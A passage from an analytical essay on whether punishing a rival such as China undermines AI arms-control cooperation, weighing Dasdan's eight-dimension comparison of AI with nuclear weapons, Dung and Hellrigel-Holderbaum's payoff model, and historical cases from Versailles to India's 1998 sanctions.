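When Germany fell behind on its timber deliveries in 1922, France lost timber, whereas if a Chinese laboratory keeps quiet about a dangerous fault, American developers may build the same fault into their own systems. The laboratory can do this damage without breaking any agreement, and the US government may never learn that it had anything to report. Even terms that only discourage routine contact could therefore harm the country that imposes them.

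The need for warnings would also continue after one side had won the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the first human-level systems might be safe and later ones unsafe, and that misuse could come years afterwards. The winner might still want China's help long after its embargo on China had stopped working.

A shared danger gives the rival some reason to help, but a warning about its own accident mainly protects other people. Moscow's early silence about Chernobyl probably came more from habit and embarrassment than from anger at the Western embargo. A rival's silence after an AI accident would likewise be poor evidence of resentment.

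### Whether AI is worse placed than past arms control

According to Hatz, critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes quickly and unpredictably. Governments also disagree about its dangers, whereas Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, warn against plans that have failed before, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) goes further, calling nuclear policy a "satisfactory template", but it covers military AI, where the analogy is closest.

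*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, December 2025), a preliminary paper, makes the most sweeping case against the comparison. It claims that AI is worse placed than chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions. The table shows the paper's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons.

| Dimension | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
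| Civilian and military uses | Separable by level of enrichment | Inseparable |
| Verification | Observable materials | Unobservable software |
| Effect on reputation | Stigma | Prestige |
| Barriers to entry | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | None |
| Time to act | Decades | Years |
| Motives | Military | Military and economic |

Three of these rows (strategic value, uses and motives) largely restate one fact, that AI is useful to both armies and businesses. This makes limits harder to accept and makes a chip embargo look like an attack on China's whole economy. The row on verification is overstated, because training a leading model still takes large numbers of chips. Dasdan accepts that governments could use chips as a chokepoint but expects better algorithms to weaken it. Barriers to entry are low only for models behind the frontier.

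Dasdan's historical benchmark is also inconsistent. The paper treats biological weapons as an arms control success and their facilities as observable, but later cites research which found that poor verification had made the Biological Weapons Convention largely ineffective. Its main evidence about AI is the rapid spread of drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, but countries at war are a poor guide to what rivals will accept in peacetime.

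Dasdan's deeper disagreement with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is about what each country wants. Dasdan holds that racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the same assumption but revise the payoffs, because racing makes catastrophe more likely and winning may not bring dominance. In their final version, each country gets 5 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

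Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 5*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better if *p* is more than 1/3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, so the exact threshold means little.

If Dasdan is right, an embargo cannot destroy voluntary restraint because none exists, and only enforcement could keep a rival to an agreement. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, an embargo could convince China that the United States will race anyway, and so prevent an agreement that both countries would have preferred. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also favour enforcement, and mention severe economic sanctions for countries that break an agreement, but they warn that hostility caused by deterrence could undermine most cooperation.

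They don't estimate how likely cooperation is. They also argued in 2025 that no real race was under way, partly because anyone could download many of the leading models. That evidence has weakened since the United States restricted foreign access to some of its strongest models. Dasdan says that a verified voluntary pause of at least a year that included the major developers would refute the paper's theory. No such pause had happened by December 2026, but the theory's critics can reply that nobody had seriously tried one.

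The eight dimensions are good reasons to expect an AI agreement to be hard to reach. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of punishment, because a technology can be hard to limit whether or not the stronger side treats its rival harshly.

### Choosing the cases

People who think harsh terms backfire usually cite Versailles, and those who think a beaten rival can become a partner cite 1945, but each side can explain away the other's example. The literature comparing AI to nuclear weapons has a similar weakness. Hatz repeats Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that the early attempt at international nuclear control is a single case and that the surviving records may be biased.

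A fair comparison would need a rule for choosing cases, set before anyone looked at the outcomes. One such rule would include every case since 1815 in which a stronger state imposed harsh, one-sided terms on a rival that kept its own government. Germany and Japan after 1945 would go in a separate group.

That rule would include the other losers of the First World War. Hungary lost about two-thirds of its territory in 1920 and later fought on Hitler's side. Turkey resisted its harsh treaty by force, negotiated a milder one in 1923, and stayed out of the Second World War until its last months. The rule would also include Finland, which had to give the Soviet Union about a tenth of its territory and $300 million in goods after 1944. Finland finished paying in 1952, stayed a democracy, and remained at peace with the Soviet Union. Unlike China, however, it was far too weak to challenge the country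 that imposed the terms.

Cases with a nuclear-armed target matter most for AI. The United States imposed sanctions on India after its nuclear tests in 1998 and lifted most of them in 2001. In 2008 the two countries completed an agreement on civilian nuclear trade, under which India opened more of its reactors to international inspectors. India cooperated after being punished, but it kept its nuclear weapons, and the United States had largely stopped trying to make it give them up.

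The set of historical cases would also need rivals that a stronger state could have punished but didn't, for comparison with those that were punished. It should include proposals that failed, such as the Baruch Plan, and limits still in force, such as the NPT. Researchers who didn't know the outcomes could rate how harsh the terms were and whether the weaker side could have ended them by complying. They would then need to check whether the weaker side kept its promises, whether it shared warnings, and whether war followed.

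Probably no historical case combines a nuclear-armed rival, recovery within months, violations that are easy to hide, and accidents that harm both sides. Researchers would have to decide how much weight to give each similarity before comparing cases, because anyone who sets the weights afterwards can make either Versailles or 1945 the decisive example.
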